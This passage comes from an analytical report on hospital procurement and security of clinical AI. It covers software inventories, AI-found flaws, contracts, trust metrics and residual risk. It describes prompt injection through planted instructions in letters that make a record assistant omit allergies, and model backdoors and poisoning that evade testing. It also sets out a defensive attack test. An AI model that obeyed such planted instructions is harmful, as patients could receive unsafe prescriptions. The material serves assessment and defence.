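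## How can a hospital assess an AI product it buys?

Even if manufacturers had to report how often attacks on their products succeed, the figures would come from the manufacturer's own setup. A hospital connects the product to its own record system, staff accounts and suppliers, and any of these connections can undo a protection that worked in the manufacturer's tests.

Suppose two hospitals buy the record assistant in the same month and install the same version.

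| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logins | Every nurse has an account | Each ward shares one account, which stays open all shift |
| Old systems | None can reach the assistant's data | A scanner's workstation runs Windows XP and sends reports to the image archive |
| Image archive | Accepts files only from machines it can identify | Accepts files from any machine on the network |
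| Network layout | The assistant can reach the record system and its three outside tools | The assistant can reach most of the hospital's servers |
| Outside suppliers | Staff switch on remote support for each repair | Suppliers' remote connections are always on |

Both hospitals use access-control software that gives the assistant only the files the logged-in person is allowed to open. At the second hospital, the ward's account is allowed to open every file on the ward. A visitor who finds the screen unlocked can ask about any patient there, and the log will record only the ward's name. An intruder who gets into the old workstation can put a false report in the archive, and the assistant will summarise it like any other report.

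The old workstation is realistic. In *Leveraging MDS2 and SBOM data for LLM-assisted vulnerability analysis of medical devices*, Stein, Pilgermann and colleagues (2025) found Windows 2000 and Windows XP in manufacturers' own lists of their devices' software.

### Deciding how much to check

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) is American guidance for buyers, written by people from hospitals, insurers, manufacturers and security companies. The council recommends that a hospital first ask whether it needs AI for the job, then classify the product's possible impact as low, medium, high or critical. Larger hospitals should assess high-risk products comprehensively, while small and rural ones can start with a basic set of questions.

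"High" seems a better classification for the record assistant than "medium", which a supplier would probably choose. "Medium" is for tools whose output people review and whose errors they catch. A doctor does sign every prescription, but reviewers can easily miss an allergy that a summary leaves out, and the "high" classification doesn't depend on someone noticing.

### Data flows and permissions

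The hospital then draws a data flow diagram of its own installation and checks it against what the software does. The most important question is whose permissions the assistant uses. If it has a single account that can open every file, the hospital is relying on the model to keep patients' records separate.

A hospital can run a first test with two invented patients. A tester logs in as one and asks about the other, then records the traffic to the drug-interaction service to check whether it contains more than a medication list. This test can reveal excessive permissions, which the hospital can often fix by changing a setting. It can't show what happens to the data on the supplier's servers, and it will probably miss rare data transfers, such as a support engineer copying records to investigate a crash.

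### The supplier's security form and software list

Many device manufacturers fill in a standard form called the MDS2 (Manufacturer Disclosure Statement for Medical Device Security), which covers topics such as logins, updates and network connections. The 2019 version has 216 fields. Stein and colleagues analysed 210 completed forms. Manufacturers confirmed in 199 of them that they kept a list of the device's software components, but confirmed in only 97 that customers could have the list. Hospitals could make 79 of the devices more secure than they were by default, and 57 came with instructions for doing so.

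The form helps a hospital find out before it pays whether a device lacks a feature, such as support for individual accounts. But the manufacturer supplies the answers, and a "yes" doesn't mean that the feature is switched on. The 2019 form also has no question about prompt injection. If the record assistant isn't a medical device, its supplier may not have a form, in which case the hospital has to send its own questions.

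A hospital should also ask for the software bill of materials (SBOM) that makers of "cyber devices" have to give the FDA. To use it, an analyst converts each component and version into a standard identifier, looks up the identifier in a public catalogue of flaws, and checks whether attackers are known to have used any of the flaws listed for it. Stein and colleagues found 16 devices that listed version 1.0.1 of OpenSSL, an encryption library. Looking up that version turns up Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014 that lets an attacker read parts of a server's memory.

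Even this simple match is uncertain. OpenSSL's developers fixed Heartbleed in release 1.0.1g, so an entry that reads only "1.0.1" doesn't show whether the device is vulnerable. An SBOM also doesn't show whether an attacker could reach the flawed component, and it may not cover the AI model. The council therefore suggests also asking for an "AI bill of materials", or equivalent documents that describe the models, their training data and the outside services they use.

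### Using language models to match flaws

Stein and colleagues' 175 SBOMs contain 35,187 entries, about 200 each, which is a lot to check by hand. They built a system of language-model agents to help. One agent looks up the device's form and SBOM, another finds matching flaws, and a third looks for known ways of exploiting them. A supervising agent passes the work between them.

The researchers gave the system eight kinds of question, such as which devices Heartbleed might affect, and ran each one ten times. The system always finished, and a step took 34 to 72 seconds on average. The answers were 70% to 100% consistent, depending on the question.

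Consistency here means agreement with the first valid answer to the same question, so a system that named the same wrong device ten times would score 100%. Stein and colleagues didn't compare the answers with an independently checked list of affected devices, so the study gives no accuracy rate. The closest measure of quality comes from an earlier stage, when two reviewers rated different models' answers to two questions without knowing which model had written them. The best model averaged 4.67 out of 5, and one that refused both questions got 1.

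The paper also contains an example of how a match can go wrong. It describes the flaw CVE-2022-25883 once as a type-checking problem in a JavaScript package and once as a memory error in touch-screen software. The public catalogue lists that number under a different package, semver.

The approach has an advantage over ordinary scanners, which probe devices over the network and can disturb equipment that is treating a patient. Stein and colleagues recommend using both. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4o-mini, the small model they used. A hospital should still test the system first on devices whose flaws its engineers already know, and count the misses and false alarms.

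### When AI finds the flaws

An SBOM check can go out of date within a day. On 17 November 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned of Java4Shell, a flaw in Java, a programming language and platform used in much hospital software. Under some conditions, the flaw lets an attacker take over a server without a password. *CISA warns of 'Java4Shell,' an AI-found Java bug* (Greig, 2026) reports that a researcher at the security firm Calif found it with AI in an hour and built a working attack in two more, for less than $200 in computing costs.

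CISA told organisations to look for copies of Java packed inside other companies' products, which may not have their own entry in a software inventory. A hospital with an SBOM for every device could still miss some of these copies. Inquisitr's *U.S. hospitals patch Java flaw that could allow remote attacks* (2026) reports that hospital IT departments were checking networks and medical devices the next day. At that point it was unclear whether the flaw affected Oracle's Cerner health record systems. *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by 19 November there were attempts to exploit the flaw but no confirmed successes.

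Other AI systems are also finding flaws, including one that Geller (2026) reported on in October in *IBM's AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse finds hundreds of Java flaws*. Google says that its Gemini 4 Argon model found a critical flaw that exposed sensitive personal information in software used by hospitals worldwide, and that earlier leading models had missed it. Google didn't name the software or say whether anyone had fixed the flaw, according to Zorz (2026) in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*. A hospital can't act on that report directly, but it can ask each supplier when it last searched its own code for flaws and which model it used, since a search that found nothing a year ago is now much weaker evidence that the code is secure.

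Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 known flaws by mid-November, with attackers still exploiting about 1.4% of them. If the same share applied in 2025, the number of exploited flaws rose from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. The share for 2026 could also rise, because attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws.

Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports a count by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by its AI. The list had 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Hospitals then have to install the available fixes. They take an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates to equipment, and 53% of hospital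 equipment has critical flaws, according to *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience in Healthcare Devices* (Hodson, 2026). Both hospital figures are repeated from other sources in this announcement of a project to build a patching tool, so they are better treated as a sign of long delays than as precise measurements.

Some of the delay in patching is reasonable. Clinical staff worry that an update will interrupt their work, and a systems engineer quoted by Inquisitr warns that patching so much so quickly makes systems less stable. A hospital that can't patch at once can still reduce the danger. For the Java flaw, CISA suggested patching internet-facing systems first and, where that was impractical, restricting access without a login and limiting the size of incoming data. A buyer should check in advance that it could apply such restrictions to the record assistant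 without switching it off.

More specific advice may arrive soon. In August 2026, the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit that writes standards, set up a group of nearly 100 health care and industry leaders to deal with the cyber risks of the most advanced models. It plans to publish a risk assessment tool and playbooks by the end of the year, Hughes (2026) reports in *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*.

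### Who is responsible for what

The company that sells the record assistant may rent the model from a second company and run it on the servers of a third. The hospital needs to ask who these companies are, which of them store prompts, and whether any can change the model without notice. The answers can reveal an unexpected supplier or a missing privacy agreement, but they usually can't rule out a backdoor, since even the seller may know little about how the model was trained.

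*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, an opinion article (Goh, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), proposes a security framework that assigns responsibility for each safeguard. The division is sensible in principle, but for a hospital that buys a finished product, several of the tasks are harder than they look.

| Safeguard | Who should do it, according to Goh and colleagues | Likely difficulty with the record assistant |
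|---|---|---|
| Use reputable training data | Developers | The seller may not have trained the model |
| Test the model for backdoors | Hospital IT security | Testers don't know the trigger |
| Log users in and limit their requests | Hospital IT security | Shared accounts make twenty nurses look like one |
| Screen letters and notes for planted instructions | Developers | They may never have seen the hospital's letters |
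| Approve changes to records | Clinicians | A busy clinician may approve without reading |

Goh and colleagues suggest limiting requests from each internet address. In a hospital, hundreds of computers may share one public address, so a strict limit could lock out a whole site. Limits on individual accounts would work better, at least at the first hospital, where everyone has an account.

Goh and colleagues also expect tests of complex clinical reasoning to expose a poisoned model more readily than exam questions do. That is plausible if the poisoning has corrupted the model's knowledge generally, but a model with a backdoor can reason normally until its trigger appears in the input, so harder questions wouldn't help much. Goh and colleagues present the framework as a concept that still needs testing in real health care settings.

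Their advice to keep audit logs is easier to follow and check. The record assistant's log should include the documents it read, its requests to outside tools, its answer and the model version. To test the log, one employee can plant a harmless instruction in a document the assistant will read, then ask a colleague to work out from the log alone why the summary was wrong. The colleague will fail if the log contains only the final summary. Even a good log can't show whether a strange sentence in a letter was an attack or a clerical error. The hospital also has to protect the log because it contains patient data.

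### A local attack test and an outage drill

For the attack test, the hospital sets up a copy of its installation with invented patients, each with a recorded allergy. Staff add letters containing planted instructions in many wordings. They also add ordinary letters for comparison, because the model may sometimes omit an allergy without any attack. They then count the summaries with a missing allergy.

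The letters should arrive by the hospital's normal route, because the same assistant could pass at one hospital and fail at another depending on how each handles them. Printing and scanning a letter could erase tiny pale text, whereas importing the original file would give the model every hidden word.

If 300 different planted letters all fail, and they are a fair sample of the attacks the hospital expects, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such attacks would succeed. That doesn't establish the earlier goal of at most 1 in 1,000. The test can find weaknesses and show which settings help, but it can't cover kinds of attack the team hasn't thought of.

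An outage drill tests the third goal, access to handover summaries. The hospital switches off the assistant for part of a shift and measures how long handover takes. It should also run a drill in which only the drug-interaction service fails. If the assistant reports that it couldn't check for interactions, a doctor can look them up. If it leaves that part out, the doctor may assume there are none.

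*Healthcare sector faces persistent supply-chain security, identity management challenges* (Geller, 2026) describes a report that urges doctors and nurses to train for cyberattacks as firefighters train for major fires, even if they expect attacks to be rare. A planned two-hour drill with extra staff will understate the problems of a long outage, but it should show whether staff can find the paper forms.

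### Contracts and HIPAA

Many of these checks depend on the supplier's permission, so the hospital should negotiate them before it signs the contract. The council's suggested terms include a right to audit security, a place to test new versions before they go live, a requirement for written consent before the supplier trains models on the hospital's data, and notice of incidents within 24 to 48 hours. In the Medicare breach, OpenAI notified the Australian agency about four weeks after it documented the incident internally.

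The council suggests that suppliers give 30 days' notice of updates, or 72 hours for security patches, and that hospitals have the right to delay or reject either. An automated version of the planted-letter test could run within 72 hours. The right to reject an update may be of little use if the supplier runs one version for all its customers, and rejecting a security patch would leave the flaw unfixed.

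A hospital can learn from negotiations what a supplier is unwilling to promise, but not whether the supplier will notice an intrusion. A duty to report intrusions within 48 hours doesn't help if the supplier fails to detect them. Small hospitals also have less power to insist on such terms.

American law sets a minimum. The HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals, and companies that handle electronic patient data for them, to assess the risks to that data and protect it. In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed a much stricter version, which would generally require organisations to install patches for critical flaws within 15 days and run a penetration test every year. The department had projected final action for May 2026 but now lists the change as a "long-term action" projected for July 2027, according to the law firm McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security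 Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), points out that such dates aren't fixed. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) explains that hospitals have to follow the existing rule until a new one takes effect. In the meantime, a hospital that wants a 15-day limit on patching has to put it in the contract.

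### What private certification tests

Suppliers often answer security questions with a certificate, such as a SOC 2 Type II report. For this report, an outside auditor checks whether the controls a company has described worked over a period of months. The report is useful evidence about things like staff access and backups. But the supplier helps decide what the audit covers, so the report may leave out the AI product or include no test of attacks on the model. The hospital should therefore read the report's scope, dates and exceptions.

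HITRUST, a private organisation whose certificates are common in American health care, reported that 99.41% of the environments it had certified had no breach in 2024. This figure doesn't show that certification prevented breaches, because companies that pay for a demanding audit may have been more careful to begin with. A fair test would need the breach rate among similar companies without a certificate. If that were also about 0.6%, certification would have made no visible difference.

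The figure also depends on companies noticing breaches and reporting them. An attack that made the record assistant leave out an allergy would probably not count, because nobody would have stolen any data. The council warns that hospitals that rely only on standard questionnaires and certificates may buy AI products whose security flaws are discovered later.

### AI that nobody approved

A hospital can make these checks only if it knows it is acquiring an AI product. The council reports that many organisations discover AI features that updates added to medical devices or record systems they already owned, without any new risk assessment.

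Staff also bring in their own tools. In 2024, an AI meeting assistant joined a meeting of hospital doctors in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed discussions about seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked there, according to *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026). No attacker was involved, and an assessment of the hospital's official products would not have found the problem.

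Bettelheim also reports a survey of 250 health care security and AI officials, in which 72% said that AI tools or agents were being deployed without the IT department's formal approval. The security company Imprivata, which commissioned the survey, has a commercial interest in the result. The question covered tools as well as agents, and only 28% of the organisations had agents in regular use, so many of the unapproved deployments were probably pilots or simpler tools such as chatbots. The survey is reasonable evidence that the practice is common, but it doesn't show that 72% of hospitals have unapproved agents.

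A hospital can search for such tools by checking for unfamiliar software accounts, connections to AI companies and unknown participants in online meetings. Imprivata's chief medical officer, Sean Kelly, suggests giving each agent credentials that work only for one task and a limited time. This would at least limit the agents that need access to the hospital's systems. But a doctor who types a patient's history into a chatbot on a personal phone needs no hospital credentials and may leave no trace on its network. Giving that doctor an approved tool for the same job would probably help more than scanning the network again.

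## Does trust in clinical AI follow its security?

A doctor who types a patient's history into an unapproved chatbot is trusting a tool that nobody at the hospital has assessed. Colleagues who use the approved record assistant may know just as little about its security. They can see whether its summaries are accurate and clear, but not which files it can open or how it would react to a planted instruction.

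Trust would follow security if people relied less on tools that are easier to attack. For that to happen, they have to learn how secure the tools are and change what they do as a result.

### What patients go by

Zhou, Hoda and Ling (2026), in *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*, surveyed 275 adults in Australia. Only 16.4% had high or very high trust in health care AI, while 51.6% had moderate trust and 32.0% low or very low trust. Their answers to more specific statements show what they want before they rely on it:

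| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Clinicians should remain responsible for the accuracy of AI outputs | 90.9% |
| I would be more comfortable if my doctor reviewed AI summaries first | 88.0% |
| AI tools may omit or misrepresent important information | 75.6% |
| I would use AI summaries if my doctor recommended them | 70.2% |
| I am concerned about how AI tools might use my health data | 66.9% |
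| Suspecting that AI wrote a summary would lower my trust in it | 42.2% |

None of these statements mentions an attacker. A planted letter could cause an omission, but most respondents were probably thinking of ordinary mistakes.

Participants also read part of an invented consultation and two summaries of it, one by GPT-4 and one by a family doctor. Without knowing which was which, 70.9% preferred the AI summary and 61.8% found it more empathetic. Only 53.8% correctly identified it as the AI's, which is no better than guessing in a sample of this size. Many explained their choices by tone, and one noticed that the doctor had written "suffers from" where the AI had written "has".

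An attacker can remove a penicillin allergy from a summary without changing its tone, so tone is a poor guide to security. But Zhou and colleagues didn't vary the accuracy of the summaries, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have noticed an omission. It also used only one short scenario. The AI's text was always Summary A, so some participants may have favoured it because it came first. The sample was unusually well educated, with 71% holding at least a bachelor's degree.

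Review by a doctor, which 88% of respondents wanted, gives less protection against an attack than they may expect. When Hauke and colleagues hid instructions in discharge letters to make a model leave disease out of its summaries, two doctors who read a sample of the summaries flagged almost none. Comparing each summary with the full record would catch more, but would use up most of the time the summary saves.

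Patients may judge the hospital instead of the tool. In *Patients’ perception of the information security management in health centers*, Peikari, Ramayah and colleagues designed a survey to test whether patients' sense of security depends on factors such as staff training, monitoring, ethics and trust in the hospital. Patients see little of the training or monitoring, so their answers reflect their impression of the hospital more than its actual security.

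### What people discuss online

In a survey, researchers choose the topics. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead examines what people raised on their own in 14 medical forums on Reddit from January 2020 to March 2026. The researchers searched about 5.8 million posts and comments for 208 keywords and found 11,981 threads about health care AI. They labelled 1,400 threads by hand and used them to train a classifier, which identified 6,514 threads that raised a security, privacy or trust concern. They developed a set of themes from 230 of these and used GPT-4o to label the rest by theme.

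| Main theme | Share of the 6,514 |
|---|---|
| Trust and responsible AI (oversight, safety, explanations, bias) | 46.0% |
| Use of data | 16.0% |
| Collection of data | 14.0% |
| Regulation and legal compliance | 12.0% |
| Security vulnerabilities | 7.0% |
| Retention of data | 5.0% |

Nayan and colleagues conclude that people worry more about checking AI's output than about protecting data. They compare human oversight, at 31.6%, with personally identifiable information, at 1.7%. This comparison is weak because both are sub-themes, and the sub-theme figures don't add up to the theme figures. The four sub-themes under "trust and responsible AI" total 72.8%, compared with 46.0% for the theme, while the two under data collection total about half of that theme's figure. The main themes are probably a safer guide, and the three about data make up 35%. Oversight and safety still rank higher,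 but by much less.

Security vulnerabilities are the main theme of only 7% of the threads, but some of these discussions are well informed. Users discussed the finding that hidden instructions could cause leading models to recommend thalidomide in pregnancy. Others pointed out that a company can comply with HIPAA and still suffer a breach, or treated FDA authorisation as a good sign but not a guarantee. Some users therefore learn from published attack tests, but about well-known general models rather than the product their own hospital has installed.

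Nayan and colleagues also describe four attitudes: exploratory, cautious, sceptical and resigned. The resigned users matter for measuring trust because someone who thinks AI in hospitals is inevitable may keep using a tool without trusting it.

These figures can't show how common distrust is, because the final sample included only threads that raised a concern. Reddit users also choose whether to take part, and they write under pseudonyms, so the researchers couldn't check who was a clinician. GPT-4o's labels seem fairly reliable, with 97% accuracy in an audit of 150 posts.

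### Asking people or watching them

Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, distinguishes perceived trust, which people report, from demonstrated trust, which they show by relying on a machine when they have something to lose. The Australian survey measured only perceived trust. Researchers can measure demonstrated trust with the trust fall game. They let people get to know a machine, then give them a new task and ask them to choose, before seeing the machine's answer, whether to leave the task to the machine or do it themselves.

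Miller argues that researchers must also vary how trustworthy the model is. An explanation that makes people trust a bad model more does harm, but researchers who test only one model would count the rise in trust as a success.

### The trust coefficient

Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, tried to detect excessive trust from people's decisions. Let H be the person's decisions, M the model's outputs and Y the correct answers. The information that H and M share is

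I(H; M) = Σ p(h, m) × log₂[ p(h, m) / (p(h) × p(m)) ],

where the sum covers every combination of decision and output. It is zero if the two are unrelated, and it grows as one becomes a better guide to the other. With t as the average time per decision, the trust coefficient is

T = [I(H; M) / t] ÷ [I(H; Y) / t].

A value above one means the decisions are closer to the model's outputs than to the truth, which suggests people are copying its mistakes. A value below one suggests they rely more on their own judgement. Schmidt and Biessmann say the measure also captures how long people take to decide, but decision time appears to cancel out, since both rates come from the same decisions.

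They tested the coefficient with online workers who sorted books into categories and labelled film reviews positive or negative. None of the workers saw the model's predictions, but some saw three highlighted words that had mattered to a prediction, chosen by one of two methods, LIME or COVAR.

| Highlighting | Books | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.946 | 0.713 |
| LIME | 0.956 | 0.961 |
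| COVAR | 0.959 | 1.215 |

Schmidt and Biessmann interpret the coefficient of 1.215 as a sign that workers trusted the model too much. But those workers were right 84.5% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those without highlights, so a value above one can accompany better decisions. The coefficients in the top row can't reflect trust in the model, because those workers saw nothing from it. As Miller objects, the coefficient measures agreement rather than reliance.

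The formula is even less informative about security. Suppose two doctors use the record assistant for 1,000 patients, half of whom have a recorded allergy, and write down whether each patient has one. One doctor copies the assistant, and the other checks the allergy list in the database. With no attack, the assistant is always right, so M and Y are identical and both doctors score 1. Even a doctor who wrote down the opposite of every answer would score 1, because the formula measures how closely two sets of answers are related, not whether they match.

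Now suppose that planted letters make the assistant omit half of the allergies:

| | Doctor who copies the assistant | Doctor who checks the database |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half of the allergies omitted | 2.61 | 0.31 |

The difference between the doctors shows up only when the test includes many attacked cases. If just one allergy in 500 went missing, the copying doctor's score would be only about 1.01. A hospital that computed the coefficient from ordinary work would therefore learn almost nothing about how its staff would cope with an attack.

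Miller describes a score of 1 as perfectly calibrated trust and anything lower as too much distrust. The example contradicts this, because the doctor who scores 0.31 gets every patient right.

### Scoring the system instead of the person

Other researchers rate how much trust a system deserves. In *Trust assessment of security for e-health systems*, Bahtiyar and Caglayan (2014) imagine software that chooses between online health services for a patient. Each program has its own security needs and calculates its trust in a service from information about that service's security. The paper's metrics are either partial, covering one property of the security system, or total, covering all of them.

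Bahtiyar and Caglayan tested the model by simulating a hospital's online appointment service. They report that it computed trust better than earlier models and worked even when security information was incomplete. The simulation provides evidence about the calculation, but it can't show that highly rated services withstand real attacks. Working with incomplete information is convenient but also a little worrying, since a service that disclosed very little could still get a score.

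*Privacy and Trust in eHealth* proposes a broader rating that combines a service's privacy and trust features with its expected health benefit and expresses the result as a verbal label. A patient who sees only the label might not realise that a large expected benefit had offset weak privacy.

The Trust Calibration Maturity Model, the four-level rating scheme by Steinmetz and colleagues, avoids this by keeping its five dimensions separate: performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. An expert who knows the system rates each one for a particular task. To reach a level, the system must meet every criterion for that level.

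For safety and security, level 2 means that some protections exist but users can't verify them, and outside companies can see what users type. At level 3, testers have attacked the system, only trusted parties can see users' data, and the developer reports where the training data came from. Level 4 requires, among other things, that even sophisticated attempts at misuse fail. If the record assistant's supplier kept its attack tests secret, the assistant would probably stay at level 2 even if it had done well in them.

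Steinmetz and colleagues give two worked examples, neither medical. They put ChatGPT with GPT-4 at level 2 for answering questions about nuclear science, partly because OpenAI didn't publish its detailed test results. They put a model that detects earthquake signals at level 1 because nobody had considered its security. They acknowledge that the criteria are somewhat subjective. They don't test whether different experts would give the same ratings, whether systems with higher ratings suffer fewer successful attacks, or whether users who see the ratings trust the systems more appropriately.

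A security score based on documents can rise without anyone testing the system. In the ongoing doctoral work described in *Towards Model-driven Trustworthiness Assessment of AI Systems*, Ekeh used public documentation to check eight language-model systems against a list of security requirements. All eight met less than 40% of the requirements. After Ekeh analysed the threats and applied security controls in a second evaluation, all eight met more than 60%. These checks are useful for finding gaps, but Ekeh didn't attack the systems before and after to see whether the controls worked.

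| Method | What it uses | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues' survey | People's answers | Perception |
| Trust fall game | Choices to use a machine or not | Reliance |
| Schmidt and Biessmann's coefficient | Decisions, model outputs and correct answers | Agreement |
| Bahtiyar and Caglayan's metrics | Information about a service's security | Evidence of security |
| Steinmetz and colleagues' model | An expert's rating | Evidence of security |
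| Ekeh's coverage score | Public documentation | Evidence of security |
| Attack test | Results of attempted attacks | Security against those attacks |

### Labels, certificates and breach news

Security labels and certificates are meant to pass such evidence on to people who can't collect it themselves. To find out whether a label works, researchers could adapt Miller's design and give staff two versions of the record assistant, one of them much easier to attack. The versions would look the same in ordinary use, so any difference in how much staff relied on them would have to come from the label. These results are invented:

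| What staff see | Rely on the secure version | Rely on the insecure version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 60% |
| The same certificate for both | 80% | 80% |
| Each version's attack success rate | 75% | 30% |

The certificate produces the most trust but does not help tell the versions apart. The attack results lower average reliance to 52.5% but are much more useful for telling them apart. A supplier that measured only average trust would choose the certificate. A real trial would also need realistic stakes. Miller accepts small cash bonuses as a way to create risk in a laboratory, but warns against applying the results to high-stakes decisions.

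Nayan and colleagues compared weekly posts in the eight weeks before and after each of five privacy events. Posts rose by a statistically detectable amount after two of the events. They peaked at about 15 a week after a leak of ChatGPT users' chat histories and billing details in March 2023, and at about 26 a week after criminals exploited MOVEit, a file-transfer program used by many organisations. Both increases faded within weeks. In the month after the ChatGPT leak, some users began advising others not to upload identifiable patient records.

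That advice is sensible, but the number of posts doesn't show whether anyone stopped using a tool. Neither event was an attack on a clinical model. If nurses relied less on the record assistant after reading about MOVEit, their trust would have fallen without any change in the assistant's security, unless the hospital also used MOVEit.

### Should trust follow evidence or institutions?

Miller thinks trust should follow evidence, as do Steinmetz and colleagues. For Miller, trust is warranted only if the machine's trustworthiness causes it. Nurses who trust a secure assistant because its summaries are pleasant to read happen to be right, but they would trust an insecure one just as much. This standard is hard to meet for security because patients would need to understand attack tests, and suppliers keep many of the results secret. The evidence can also go out of date suddenly, as it did for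 much hospital software in November 2026, when CISA warned of the Java4Shell flaw.

Most users can't judge security themselves, so the alternative is for them to trust institutions and accountable people. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people's trust in health care AI depends less on algorithms than on the systems that govern them. One of their participants had little trust in the AI but trusted health care providers to choose ethical technology. People treat medicines in much the same way, since few patients read the trial data before taking them.

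Relying on trust in the institution works only if someone there examines the evidence. Patients may trust a hospital where the staff on each ward share one login as much as a hospital where every nurse has an account. Institutional trust therefore leaves the hospital, instead of the patient, to judge how much trust the system deserves.

It also has to be clear who is responsible. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 20 people in the United States who develop, introduce or use health care AI. The interviewees disagreed about what makes a system "agentic", and Aránguiz Dias and colleagues argue that this confusion lets developers, hospitals and regulators each place responsibility on someone else. They add that under US malpractice law, doctors can be blamed both for following harmful AI advice and for ignoring helpful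 advice. Only two of the 20 were listed as clinical end users, so the interviews reflect the views of people who build and introduce these systems more than those of ward staff.

Most of Zhou and colleagues' respondents would hold the clinician responsible for accuracy. That is reasonable for mistakes a clinician can see, but much less so when a planted letter has caused the assistant to remove an allergy. The clinician didn't choose the assistant's permissions and usually can't read its logs. The hospital and the supplier control both, so they are better placed to take responsibility for its security.

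Of the two views, the institutional one seems more realistic for patients, and the evidence-based one is the right standard for whoever buys and runs the tool. Clinicians are in between, because they can use a specific warning but don't need a maturity rating. If the hospital finds in its own test that planted letters sometimes remove allergies from summaries, it can tell doctors to check the allergy list in the database before they prescribe. Doctors can then rely on the assistant less for allergies and keep using it for everything else.

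## When is it reasonable to rely on clinical AI that is not fully secure?

When an assistant has a known weakness that can make it omit a patient's allergy, a hospital can keep using it and tell doctors to check the allergy list before they prescribe. It could instead withdraw the assistant until the supplier fixes the weakness, or change the installation so that an omitted allergy can't lead to a prescription. People who work on clinical AI disagree about which of these should come first.

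### Withholding a tool until it resists known attacks

Anyone can copy a published attack, which is a good reason to fix the weakness before patients depend on the tool. Lee, Jun and colleagues, whose hidden instructions produced unsafe advice in 94% of test dialogues, conclude that models urgently need better protection before clinical use. Waiting is also easiest before the tool is in use, because once a ward has organised its handovers around AI summaries, removing them disrupts care, and the hospital may keep a tool it would never have bought had it known about the weakness.

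Hospitals can't count on noticing that a tool is failing, either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who work with AI, describes how hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't see the overall pattern. An attacker who tried to stay hidden would probably be harder to notice than this ordinary failure.

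If a clinical AI tool must pass security testing before it is used, it is hard to decide what counts as passing. A rule that no known attack may ever succeed would probably exclude every language model that reads letters from outside the organization. If a few successful attacks are acceptable, somebody has to set the limit, which is hard to do without considering what patients lose while they wait for the tool.

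For some AI tools, patients lose a lot if hospitals wait for better security. In MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial with 105,934 participants, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan. At those rates, a programme that screens 20,000 women a year would find about 28 fewer cancers if it delayed using AI for a year. The trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused trouble), so the number of lives that would be lost because of the delay is unknown. In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it.

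For other tools, patients may lose very little if a hospital waits. Sánchez also describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A supplier that quoted only the 92% would greatly overstate what patients lose if a hospital declines the tool.

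### Accepting residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a manufacturer or hospital has put its chosen protections in place. Device regulation lets a manufacturer sell a product with some residual risk if the benefits outweigh it. The best argument for this is that care without AI also harms people. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people a year in the United States. Since no perfectly secure tool is available, it is sensible to compare clinical AI with the care patients would otherwise get.

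Regulators explain poorly how to weigh the risk of an attack against a device's benefit. *Consideration of Cybersecurity Risks in the Benefit-Risk Analysis of Medical Devices* (Freyer, Jahed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 laws, standards and guidance documents from seven jurisdictions and international bodies. Only eight gave a method or an example, and four of those were not designed for security. The documents also differ on when a benefit-risk analysis is needed. Some require it only if a risk is still unacceptable after further protection. Others always require it, because risks that are tolerable separately may be unacceptable together.

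AAMI's report TIR57 gives one of the few worked examples, which concerns a device that stores personal information and delivers life-saving treatment. According to the report, the treatment doesn't justify an unacceptable risk of exposing the information. The manufacturer has to weigh that risk against the benefit of storing the information on the device. Likewise, a hospital can't use the value of the record assistant's summaries to justify giving the model access to every file if the model could write the same summaries with access to only one.

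### Limiting what the tool can read and do

When a hospital restricts access, as in the design that lets the record assistant open only one patient's file, it doesn't have to know how often people will attack the system or how well the latest model resists.

The approach doesn't work for harm that arises when the tool does its main job. For example, false diagnoses in data fields still misled Kearns's redesigned report-writer most of the time.

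### Where the three positions differ

Everyone in this debate can accept the same attack tests. Their differences are easier to see in a simple formula:

expected harm = attempted attacks × share that succeed × harm per success.

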